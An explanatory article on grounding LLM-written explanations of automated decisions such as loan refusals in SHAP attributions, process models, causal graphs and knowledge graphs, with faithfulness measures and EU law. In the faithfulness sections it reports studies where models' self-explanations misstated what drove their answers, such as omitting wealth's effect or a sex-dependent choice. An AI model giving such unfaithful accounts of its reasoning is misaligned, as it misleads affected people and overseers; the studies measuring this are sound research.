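# Grounding language-model explanations of automated decisions in causal models, process knowledge and knowledge graphs

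## Decisions, explanations and the language model in between

Organisations increasingly let software make or prepare decisions about people. For example, a bank's model scores a loan application, a workflow system routes a permit request, and a hospital's model predicts a patient's risk of death. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for finding out why such a system gave its answer. These methods mostly produce numbers and charts. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been giving those numbers to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and asking it to write the explanation in ordinary prose. Grounding the language model means giving it specific outside information to write from, such as figures about the decision or a description of the process the case went through.

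The deciding system is the model, rule set or process that produced the decision. A separate analysis or the system's own records provide evidence about that decision, and the language model turns the evidence into text. Usually, the language model took no part in the decision and cannot inspect the system that made it. Anything it writes about the case beyond this evidence comes from its general training.

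Part of the demand for explanations is legal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" when a decision about them is based on the output of a high-risk system, and credit scoring counts as high-risk (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*). Staff want explanations too. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn scores, rule outputs and policy into prose for call-centre workers and compliance officers.

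### Feature attribution and SHAP

The most common evidence is a feature attribution, a signed number for each input (or "feature") that measures how far the input pushed the model's output up or down. The dominant method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it from a game-theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

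In an invented example, a lender's model takes an applicant's income and existing debt and returns a probability of default. Its average output over all applicants is 0.20. This is the base value, the best guess about an applicant when nothing is known about them. One applicant has a low income and large debts, and the model gives her a probability of 0.70. SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 between the two inputs. The expected output is 0.35 given only her income and 0.30 given only her debt. How much each input adds therefore depends on which is considered first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

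| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| Debt first | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.275 | 0.225 |

Base value and SHAP values add up to the output: 0.20 + 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.70. For n inputs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected output if one knows only the inputs in S. With two inputs both weights are one half. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has three properties together: the numbers sum to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Computing the values exactly can be expensive, since with twenty inputs there are over half a million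 sets S for each of them. Practical versions therefore take shortcuts, and a common one is to treat the inputs as independent of each other, which income and debt are not. An older method, LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gets its numbers by fitting a simple model to the complex one's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case.

The averaging loses information about how the attributes interact, which matters when someone has to explain the decision in words. In the example, low income and large debts each raise the output only slightly alone, but together they raise it a lot. A different model could output 0.475 for low income alone, 0.425 for large debts alone and, like the original, 0.70 for both. Its SHAP values for this applicant would be exactly the same. "Your debts are too high for someone on your income" describes the original model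 well but the second one poorly, because in the second model debt counts equally at every income. A writer who has only the two attributions cannot tell which model is in use.

### From a table to a letter

A loan applicant can do little with a number such as +0.135, but prose helps. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish a description, which puts the attributions into words, from a narrative, which relates the important features to each other and to the context in a story-like form. "Income raised your risk score most, followed by debt" is a description. The sentence about debts too high for an income belongs to a narrative. Unlike a description, a narrative can make claims that are not in the table.

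Van den Bulck and colleagues illustrate the usual pipeline with German Credit, a real dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It gave one applicant a 70% probability of being a bad credit risk, well above their 25% threshold for refusal. They computed the SHAP values, ranked them by size and kept the top three: a loan term of 48 months, a checking account holding between 0 and 200 Deutsche Mark, and a credit history labelled "critical", which nevertheless pushed towards approval. They put these in a prompt with a description of the data, a short explanation of SHAP values, and the applicant's profile beside averages for accepted applicants. The task in the prompt was to write a letter of at most 250 words that quoted no SHAP numbers and included advice on what to do next.

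Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter. The researchers checked it and found that it got every value, every direction and the order of importance right, which smaller language models often failed to do. But parts of the letter don't come from the SHAP table. It explains that a low balance signals a "limited financial cushion", which is a sensible guess about lending in general, but the random forest splits on account categories and does not represent a cushion. The letter also advises a term closer to 18 months, although the pipeline never reruns the forest with a shorter term to check whether the risk would drop below 25%.

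### Three kinds of structured knowledge

Attributions cover only a model's inputs and output, but people also ask about other parts of a decision. For example, the low-income applicant might have waited eleven days for her refusal and want to know why it took so long and whether the bank's policy allowed the loan she asked for.

A process model is a graph of the activities in a process and the order in which they may follow one another. The lender's model might start with receiving the application, continue through an identity check, income verification and scoring, and end with the decision, with a side branch to a clerk when the income papers are incomplete. Software can draw such a graph from an event log, which records when each activity happened in each case. An explanation can then use the graph to show that her application took the branch to the clerk.

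The arrows in a causal graph show which variables change when somebody changes another from outside, an operation called an intervention. The order of events does not show this. For example, the identity check may precede income verification in every recorded case, but if verification is really waiting for a letter from the employer, a faster identity check will not bring the decision forward. Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, make this point about standard process-mining software, which finds the order of activities. One needs the causal dependencies to tell whether skipping an activity would shorten a loan approval. Similarly, a SHAP attribution of 0.275 to income describes the scoring model and does not show that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

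A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (her application, is for, car loan), (car loan, has maximum term, 36 months) and (36-month maximum, appears in, lending policy). A program can follow these links from her application to the policy. *Process Knowledge-Infused AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) describes knowledge graphs as "structured but not ordered", in contrast to process knowledge, which is a sequence of steps an expert would follow.

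All this can make a letter more detailed, but whether it makes the letter more accurate about the decision depends on what system made the decision. If the question is why the application took eleven days, the process produced the delay, so an accurate process model with its causal graph is the right kind of evidence. If the question is why the scoring model refused her, the 36-month rule is relevant only if the model, or a rule check alongside it, applied that rule. Otherwise, a letter citing the rule could describe the bank's policy correctly but give the wrong reason for the refusal.

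Developers have four ways of getting such knowledge to the language model. The simplest is to put it in the prompt. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a software library, does this by printing the SHAP values as a table and adding a field for background on what the model is for. Retrieval adds a search for passages or triples relevant to the case. With a tool call, the language model sends a request to another program, for instance to query the event log, and bases its explanation on the result. TalkToModel, an earlier dialogue system, worked similarly, choosing an XAI method to suit the user's question. Training puts the knowledge into the language model's weights. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) trains Llama-2, an open model from Meta, first on texts about the domain, then on general findings from a SHAP analysis, and finally on worked examples that pair a case's twenty most important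 features with a correct answer.

Those responsible for the letters can keep a prompt, a search result or a tool's reply on file, and a reviewer can check the text against it. Knowledge trained into the model's weights leaves no such record, and it goes out of date when the lender replaces its scoring model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard vocabulary. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a separate text generator trained on examples of explanations favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but wrong explanation. Asking readers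 cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because if they could tell by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An experiment in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) shows that a text needs little evidence to be convincing. An image classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile. Blurring a cloud in the picture changed its answer, so the cloud had mattered. When the prompt included that fact, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might look like the trail of a launch. Without that fact, GPT-4 wrote that the classifier might have confused the lighthouse's elongated shape with a missile. Most people would guess the same, but nothing in the prompt supported it. Across six such pictures, 75.4% of respondents found the narratives with evidence at least as convincing as the explanations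 they had written themselves, and 66.8% found the same for the narratives without evidence.

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this kind of fluency in language models to training on vast amounts of human writing and then on human ratings, both of which reward text that follows familiar patterns of reasoning. Including a SHAP table in the prompt limits the guessing but does not eliminate it. In one loan narrative that Martens and colleagues print, the applicant lives in his "own house", although the table in the prompt lists him as renting.

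The pipeline also has to preserve faithfulness in two steps, from the deciding system to the table and from the table to the text. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check narratives against the SHAP table and state that the result carries over to the prediction model only if the table is itself faithful to that model. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, make a similar division between an algorithmic level, which covers fidelity to the model, and a later, "social" level, where the language model makes the result readable for laypeople. The division is sensible in principle, but somebody still has to check that the explanation is faithful after the language model has rewritten it.

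Sometimes the language model itself makes the decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) both have language models classify borrowers, ask them in which direction each input pushes the decision, and compare the answers with SHAP values computed from outside the model. Computing these values takes about 440 model runs per borrower for a dataset with 21 inputs. The comparison is necessary because a model's account of itself is also generated text. Such a model may still have an advantage in explaining its decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe their own internal features, and that this skill relies on privileged access to them. A language model explaining a bank's random forest has no such access, and what follows is mainly about this case.

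### Where the idea came from

The call for structured knowledge predates the use of language models to write the explanations. It came in part from business process management, which deals with how organisations run and improve sequences of work. In their 2022 manifesto, *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Fournier and colleagues imagined systems that choose their own next steps within set limits. They argued that looking at such a step alone is often not enough to explain it. In their example, a patient is waiting for surgery when a new lab result removes the need to operate. To explain or correct the situation, the system must trace back to the point where surgery was planned. They proposed doing this with causal reasoning and knowledge graphs built from events. In the same year, Sheth and colleagues argued from medicine that an AI system assessing depression or suicide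 risk should go through the ordered questions of a clinical questionnaire, so that its explanation would follow steps a clinician already knows.

The narratives began separately, with Martens and colleagues in September 2023. In a test with 68 laypeople, 83.8% picked the correct summary of a credit assessment after reading a narrative, compared with 33.8% after looking at a SHAP plot. Early prompts were simple. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) lists each feature with its value, contribution and average, and asks for "simple narratives". *Explingo* (2024) added a second language model to grade the first model's narratives, and He and Martens (2026) moved the work to language-model agents in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. Fahland and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2024 with SAX4BPM, a system that puts process, causal and attribution evidence into one prompt.

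By 2026, process researchers often planned for the deciding system to be an AI agent. The successor manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), makes explainability one of four capabilities that every such agent needs. The agent's explanations should respect the limits set for it, take in the context that affected its behaviour, reflect the causal dependencies among its actions, and make sense to the people or agents who receive them. The requirement on causal dependencies comes closest to faithfulness, but none of these requirements explicitly covers whether an explanation must match whatever led the agent to its choice.

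## Choosing what the explanation must be true of

An explanation of a refused loan can be about the model that made the decision, the whole procedure, or the world. An explanation of the model covers which inputs led to its output. The procedure also includes the steps that produced those inputs, any separate rule checks, and any clerk who confirmed the result. An explanation about the world covers questions such as whether people with large debts really do default more often. Developers have to choose which of the three to explain before they choose the knowledge to put in the prompt, because a fact that helps to explain one can mislead readers about another.

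Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, illustrate the gap between the model and the world with a 32-year-old loan applicant. She has $4,000 in her account, and the bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000. Suppose the bank is right about the model, so that changing only her balance would turn the output into an approval. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years. But by then she will be 34, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. The bank's calculation raised her balance while holding her age fixed, which she can't do by saving.

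Günther and colleagues note that the opposite mistake is also common. People read SHAP values as evidence of real causes, although the values describe only the model.

### A past default that the model ignores

The gap between the model and the procedure is easier to miss. In an invented example, a lender's model refuses every application with a loan grade of D or worse. An earlier step in the procedure assigns the grade. That step gave one applicant a B, then lowered the grade to D because she had once defaulted on a loan. The model also receives a yes/no flag for past defaults but doesn't use it.

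To find out whether the lender refused the applicant because of her past default, one can change one input at a time and run the system again.

| What changes | Grade the model receives | Flag the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D | Yes | Refuse |
| The flag alone | D | No | Refuse |
| The grade alone | B | Yes | Approve |
| The default itself, before grading | B | No | Approve |

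Flipping the flag alone doesn't change the decision, so "refused because of a past default" is false of the model. The same sentence is true of the procedure, because removing the default before the grading step brings approval. The table doesn't show whether, in the world, her old default makes her less likely to repay this loan. To find out, the lender would need data on how similar borrowers repaid.

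Different people need different answers. If the default belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant needs to hear about the procedure to know which record to correct. An engineer who wants to stop old defaults from affecting decisions needs to know about both, since deleting the flag from the model's inputs would achieve nothing.

Now suppose the developer adds to the prompt the lending policy's rule that past defaults lower the grade. A language model needs this rule to explain the procedure. But if its task is to explain the model, it could easily combine the rule with the flag marked "yes" and write that the model counted the flag against her, which would be false even though every fact in the prompt is true.

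A SHAP table doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a quarter of all applicants have a past default, all of them have grades of D or worse, and everyone else has a C or better. The model then refuses a quarter of applicants, so the base value is 0.25, and SHAP has to divide the remaining 0.75 of this applicant's refusal between grade and flag. Software that treats the inputs as independent gives the grade 0.75 and the flag 0. Günther and colleagues use this version, which the standard Python package offers. Under the definition given earlier, each input gets 0.375, because knowing either one alone makes refusal certain.

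The 0.375 for the flag reflects only that flags and low grades occur together, though it might look like a correct explanation of the procedure. The number would be the same if the grading step had ignored defaults and lowered the grade for low income, provided that the people with defaults were also the people with low income. Explaining the procedure requires knowing what the grading step did.

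### Explaining a stand-in

A surrogate model is a simpler or separately trained model that stands in for the system being explained. Developers may use one because the real system is too complex to interpret or because its vendor gives them no access. The resulting explanation may be faithful to the surrogate but not to the system.

For example, a developer could train a small decision tree to copy the lender's past decisions. Flag and grade always go together in the records, so a tree that splits only on the flag reproduces every decision. "Refused because of the past-default flag" is then a faithful account of the tree but false of the real model. To discover this, the developer would have to test the real model on a combination that the records don't contain, such as a grade of B with the flag set to "yes".

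Attribution methods carry a similar risk. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats SHAP, like LIME, as a simple stand-in for the complex model. SHAP's stand-in is a sum with one term per input. Günther and colleagues show how this can mislead when the complex model doesn't work like a sum. They plotted age's SHAP values for a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. But when they varied only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The plot leaves out the SHAP values of the other inputs, which can also change with age.

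They also prove a limit on how far the sum can be from the real model, f. Take a group of similar cases. Among those that share the same age, the SHAP value for age may still vary, because it depends on the other inputs. If this leftover variance averages at most ε for each of the d inputs, then there is a sum of one-input functions, g, with

E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ] ≤ d²ε

With ten inputs and ε = 0.0001, the mean squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error on a predicted probability is at most 0.1. With twenty inputs, the limit on the typical error rises to 0.2. These are upper limits, and developers can fit g and measure its actual error. But an error of 0.1 matters a lot to an applicant close to the threshold.

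Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "explanation card" to each explanation. For SHAP, the card shows the highest and lowest change in the prediction found by varying one input for each of the similar patients. If the range is wide, a doctor knows not to read the SHAP plot as a description of the model's behaviour. Attaching a card seems a sensible precaution for narratives too.

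### Comparing the text with the attributions

The simplest measures of faithfulness compare the explanation with an attribution table. For each input that the text mentions, a person or a second language model notes the stated value, the stated direction and the place in the order of importance. If the text mentions m inputs, then

sign agreement = (1/m) × Σ 1[ stated direction of i = sign of φᵢ ]

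where 1[…] is one if the two match and zero otherwise. Value agreement replaces the direction with the input's value, such as an income of $50,000, and compares it with the applicant's data. Rank agreement compares the stated order with the order of the attributions by size. A letter that names four inputs and gets one direction wrong has a sign agreement of 0.75.

These checks are easy to run and catch plain errors. But if the table assigns 0.375 to the flag, a letter that gives the flag as a reason for the decision will pass, whether or not the flag affected the decision.

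### Changing an input

Other tests rerun the deciding system. Agarwal and colleagues describe two versions. The tester can alter inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant and measure how often the decision changes, or alter inputs that it treats as important and measure how often the decision stays the same. In both versions, a lower rate indicates a more faithful explanation.

The result depends on where the tester makes the change. Flipping the flag leaves the refusal in place, so a letter citing the past default fails. Removing the default before the grading step reverses the decision, so the same letter passes. The test therefore needs a specified target, as the explanation does.

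It can also reject a correct explanation. If the applicant's income were also below a fixed minimum, raising her grade alone would not get her a loan, even though the grade was sufficient for refusal. Methods that look for minimal sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a decision, handle this case better.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to the whole approach. One test of how faithfully language models explain their own answers inserts words into a question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the new words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model might produce the answer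 and the explanation through different internal processes. When they ran the existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They classify it, too, as a consistency measure.

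The objection is right about a model's internal computation, but it applies less to a loan applicant who wants to know whether a different grade would have changed the decision. That question is about outputs, and the lender can answer it by running the model.

### Comparing what is cited with what has an effect

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn the input-change test into a score. They split a question into concepts, such as the ages of two job candidates, and define three quantities for a question x and a concept C:

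- Causal effect: CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′, of D_KL( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )
- Explanation-implied effect: EE(x, C) = the average, over all values of C including the original, of the probability that the explanation cites C as a reason
- Faithfulness: F(x) = the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. F is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and negative when they tend to cite the ones that don't.

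The researchers tested three language models that explained their own answers. They used 30 questions from a social-bias benchmark and 30 from medical licensing exams. The social-bias questions ask the model to choose between two people on weak evidence. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote it with one concept replaced or removed. The researchers collected 50 responses per question and estimated the scores with a statistical model that pools information across questions, because each question contains few concepts.

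| Model explaining itself | Social bias, F (90% interval) | Medical, F (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answers, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32). Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. But when the men's wealth was removed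 from the question, it often picked the one who had asked for help. Its explanations therefore left out the effect that mentioning wealth had on its refusal to choose.

Matton and colleagues assume that one can change each concept without affecting the others. This assumption suits an explanation of the deciding model, where a tester can set the flag and the grade separately, but not an explanation of the procedure, where removing the default also changes the grade.

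### Helping an observer predict

Mayne and colleagues start from what an explanation is for. A faithful one, they argue, should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, one that differs in at most two features.
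3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and sees the original answer both times.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

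NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Negative values mean the explanations mislead the predictor.

This study also had models explain themselves. It covered 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

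The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the family. They take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the other models' explanations still produced most of the gain, probably because these language models judge such cases in similar ways. There is no guarantee that a language model judges cases the way a bank's random forest does, so neither result is much evidence of how faithful its letters about the forest's decisions would be.

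The procedure itself would work well for a bank, which could ask people to predict its model's output for similar applicants, with and without reading the letter. The bank's model would also be easier to predict than a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. For one of the models Mayne and colleagues tested, this randomness alone capped NSG at 77.8%.

However, the score depends on which similar cases are used. Mayne and colleagues use real records because artificial edits often produce implausible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. But in the bank's real records, every applicant with a past default has a grade of D or worse. An observer who reads "refused because of the past-default flag" would predict every decision correctly, so the explanation would get a perfect score despite being false of the model. To test faithfulness to the model, the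 bank needs some artificial applicants whose flag and grade don't match.

### What the law requires

The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act gives some guidance on the choice of target. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the organisation that took the decision to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

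The system's role is a fact about the procedure. Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements", but they plausibly include both the model's decisive inputs and the earlier steps that set them. In the example, a letter that mentioned only the D grade would be true of the model but would arguably omit a main element. A better letter would tell the applicant that a past default lowered her grade from B to D and that the scoring system refuses every application with a D or worse. Article 86 doesn't require the bank to show that past defaults predict non-payment.

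It is less clear when the right takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems but keeping 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment didn't postpone, so formally it has applied since August 2026. However, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain how far a person can use the right before December 2027.

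Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps its old scoring model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

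The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it also gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision where such decisions are permitted, but the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a recital. Unlike Article 86, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the rule doesn't apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee merely rubber-stamps it.

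*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) finds a similar emphasis on procedure in the guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses. Under these guidelines, organisations should state which categories of data they used, why those data are pertinent, how they built a person's profile and how they used it in the decision. They don't have to disclose the model's inner workings. Explaining why the data are pertinent requires some knowledge of the world, but most of the list concerns what the organisation did with the data, which a table of attributions doesn't show.

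## Supplying knowledge of the business process

Explaining why a refusal took eleven days requires a record of what happened to the application and a way to compare it with other applications. A SHAP table for the scoring model doesn't provide these. Many organisations already have the record, because their workflow software logs each step when somebody finishes it.

### From event log to process model

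Process researchers call such an entry an event. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) defines an event as having four parts: an activity, the case it belongs to, a timestamp, and any further attributes, such as the amount of a loan. A case is one run through the process, here one loan application. The events of a case, in chronological order, form a trace.

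The following invented event log covers four applications. Each number is the day the activity finished. Case D belongs to the applicant who waited eleven days.

| Case | Receipt | Identity check | Clerk requests papers | Income verification | Credit record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

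To find the process behind the log, software counts how often one activity directly follows another, with nothing in between.

| Activity | Directly followed by | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Identity check | 4 |
| Identity check | Income verification | 2 |
| Identity check | Credit record | 1 |
| Identity check | Clerk | 1 |
| Clerk | Income verification | 1 |
| Income verification | Credit record | 3 |
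| Credit record | Income verification | 1 |
| Income verification | Decision | 1 |
| Credit record | Decision | 3 |

Process discovery turns such counts into a graph. *Why are my Pizzas late?* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple rule that keeps the order found in the log, except between two activities that each directly precede the other in some cases. Income verification and the credit record are such a pair, because case B reverses their order. Neither seems to need the other, so the rule drops both arrows between them. Seven arrows remain. Receipt leads to the identity check, which leads to the credit record, income verification and the clerk. The clerk's work also leads to income verification, and both income verification and the credit record lead to the decision.

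Real logs contain mistakes and exceptions, so practical algorithms also consider how often each order occurs. The Heuristics Miner, which the pizza study used, scores a possible arrow from a to b as

( |a > b| − |b > a| ) / ( |a > b| + |b > a| + 1 )

where |a > b| is the number of times b directly follows a. For income verification and the credit record, this gives (3 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. In a log of 1,000 cases with the same proportions, the score would be about 0.5, and every other arrow would score above 0.99. But if only ten of the 1,000 cases had the credit record first, the score would be 0.98 and the algorithm would probably draw the arrow. An explanation based on that graph would describe a fixed order that staff don't always follow.

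The graph for the four cases also allows behaviour that isn't in the log. For example, it allows staff to fetch the credit record while the clerk is still waiting for papers, although nobody did so in case D. If a letter admitted that the bank could have saved a day this way, that claim would be a generalisation from case B. The graph also describes what staff did, which may differ from what they should have done. Dumas and colleagues use the term "process frame" for the procedures, regulations and other restrictions that a system has to respect. An explanation needs evidence about the frame to call a step "required", since a step can be common without being compulsory.

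The log already shows where the application in case D was delayed. It took eleven days, while the other three took four or five. Seven of those eleven days passed between the identity check and the end of the clerk's work, and afterwards the application moved at the normal speed. But the log records only when each step finished, so it doesn't show whether the clerk worked on the file for a week or the file sat in a queue. Without an attribute such as "papers incomplete", it also doesn't show why the clerk got the file.

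*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) simplifies the log further, keeping only the activity names and using the timestamps just to put events in order. That is enough for the paper's purpose of explaining predictions of categories, such as a case's outcome, but an explanation based on such a log couldn't mention the seven days.

### How SAX4BPM stores and combines the evidence

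SAX4BPM, from IBM Research and Eindhoven University of Technology, collects this kind of evidence for a language model. SAX stands for situation-aware explainability. Fahland and colleagues define a SAX explanation as one that is causally sound and takes into account the process context in which a condition occurred. A condition can be any state or outcome of a process, such as a late delivery.

The system stores the log in Neo4j, a graph database. In the design that Fahland and colleagues published with the pizza example, each event is a node with a timestamp and a link to its case, and directly-follows links connect consecutive events of the same case. Each activity also has a node, and two kinds of link connect these activity nodes. The "flows to" links come from process discovery, and the "causes" links come from causal discovery.

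In the lender's database, the applicant's income verification on day 9 would be one event, linked to the clerk's work on day 8. A separate link between the two activities would record that the clerk's work generally flows to income verification. A letter about her delay needs both kinds of link. With only the links between activities, a language model could name the clerk as a possible source of delay but would have no evidence that her application went to the clerk.

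The first service, Mining4Process, runs process discovery. For this, IBM's *SAX4BPM* library uses PM4Py, an open-source process-mining package, and accepts logs in several standard formats. Users can browse the variants, which are groups of cases with the same sequence of activities (such as cases A and C), and choose one for further analysis.

Causal4Process then infers causal dependencies among the activities from their execution times. Users can compare the resulting graph with the process model to look for discrepancies. However, choosing a single variant limits what they can find. Every case in the same variant as case D went to the clerk, so there are no cases without this detour to compare them with, and the detour can't show up as a cause of delay.

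A context service adds attributes that may affect the process but are missing from the process model. X4Process estimates how important these attributes are. NLP4X then combines the user's question and the views the user has selected into one prompt and sends it to the language model, for which Fahland and colleagues used GPT-4.

The language model receives each view as JSON, a text format made up of nested names and values. For the lender's log, part of a process view in this format might look like this:

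```
{"identity check": {"income verification": 2,
                    "credit record": 1,
                    "clerk": 1}}
```

The numbers are counts of cases, and the nesting represents order in time. The text itself doesn't make this clear, so the prompt has to include an explanation. Otherwise, a language model could easily mistake the numbers for strengths of influence and write that the identity check delays income verification.

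### Feature importance that follows the process rules

Lenders can't easily rerun a business process with a different input, as they can a scoring model. *Model-informed LIME Extension for Business Process Explainability* (Amit, Fournier and colleagues, 2022) points out that each run takes a long time, may cost money and may depend on people's tacit knowledge. Analysts therefore train a surrogate model on the event log and compute feature importance for the surrogate. SAX4BPM does this too.

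A further difficulty is that LIME explains a case using artificial neighbours that can be impossible in the real process, because it generates them by varying each input separately. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with a loan process. Applications for $1,000 or more get a credit check, and smaller ones get a risk assessment. Applications with a credit score below 700 or a risk score of at least 0.6 go to a skilled agent, and the rest go to a novice.

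One application was for about $1,025 and had a credit score of 422, so it went to a skilled agent. LIME might compare it with an application for $900 that had a credit check, or with one that had a score of 750 but went to a skilled agent. Every real application has either a credit score or a risk score, never both. In the researchers' test, all the neighbours LIME used for comparison broke this rule.

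Their extended version of LIME edits the neighbours so that they follow the same route as the original case, then deletes any that still break a rule. So the process knowledge affects the importance values before a language model receives them.

Amit and colleagues simulated 1,000 applications, trained a decision tree on 800 and explained its decisions on the other 200. Ordinary and extended LIME agreed on the most important feature in 151 cases. For the remaining 49, two of the researchers independently chose the feature they expected to matter most. They agreed on 47, and their choice matched extended LIME in 36 of these (77%) and ordinary LIME in 11 (23%).

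This suggests that following the process rules brings the explanations closer to what people who know the process expect. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers judged the explanations by their own expectations and didn't check either version against the rules they had written to generate the simulated decisions.

Ordinary LIME also may not have been wrong. In 46 of the 49 disputed cases, its explanation was the type of agent, while extended LIME's was the credit score or risk score. These scores determine which agent gets the application, much as the past default determined the loan grade in the earlier example, so both explanations could be true of the procedure.

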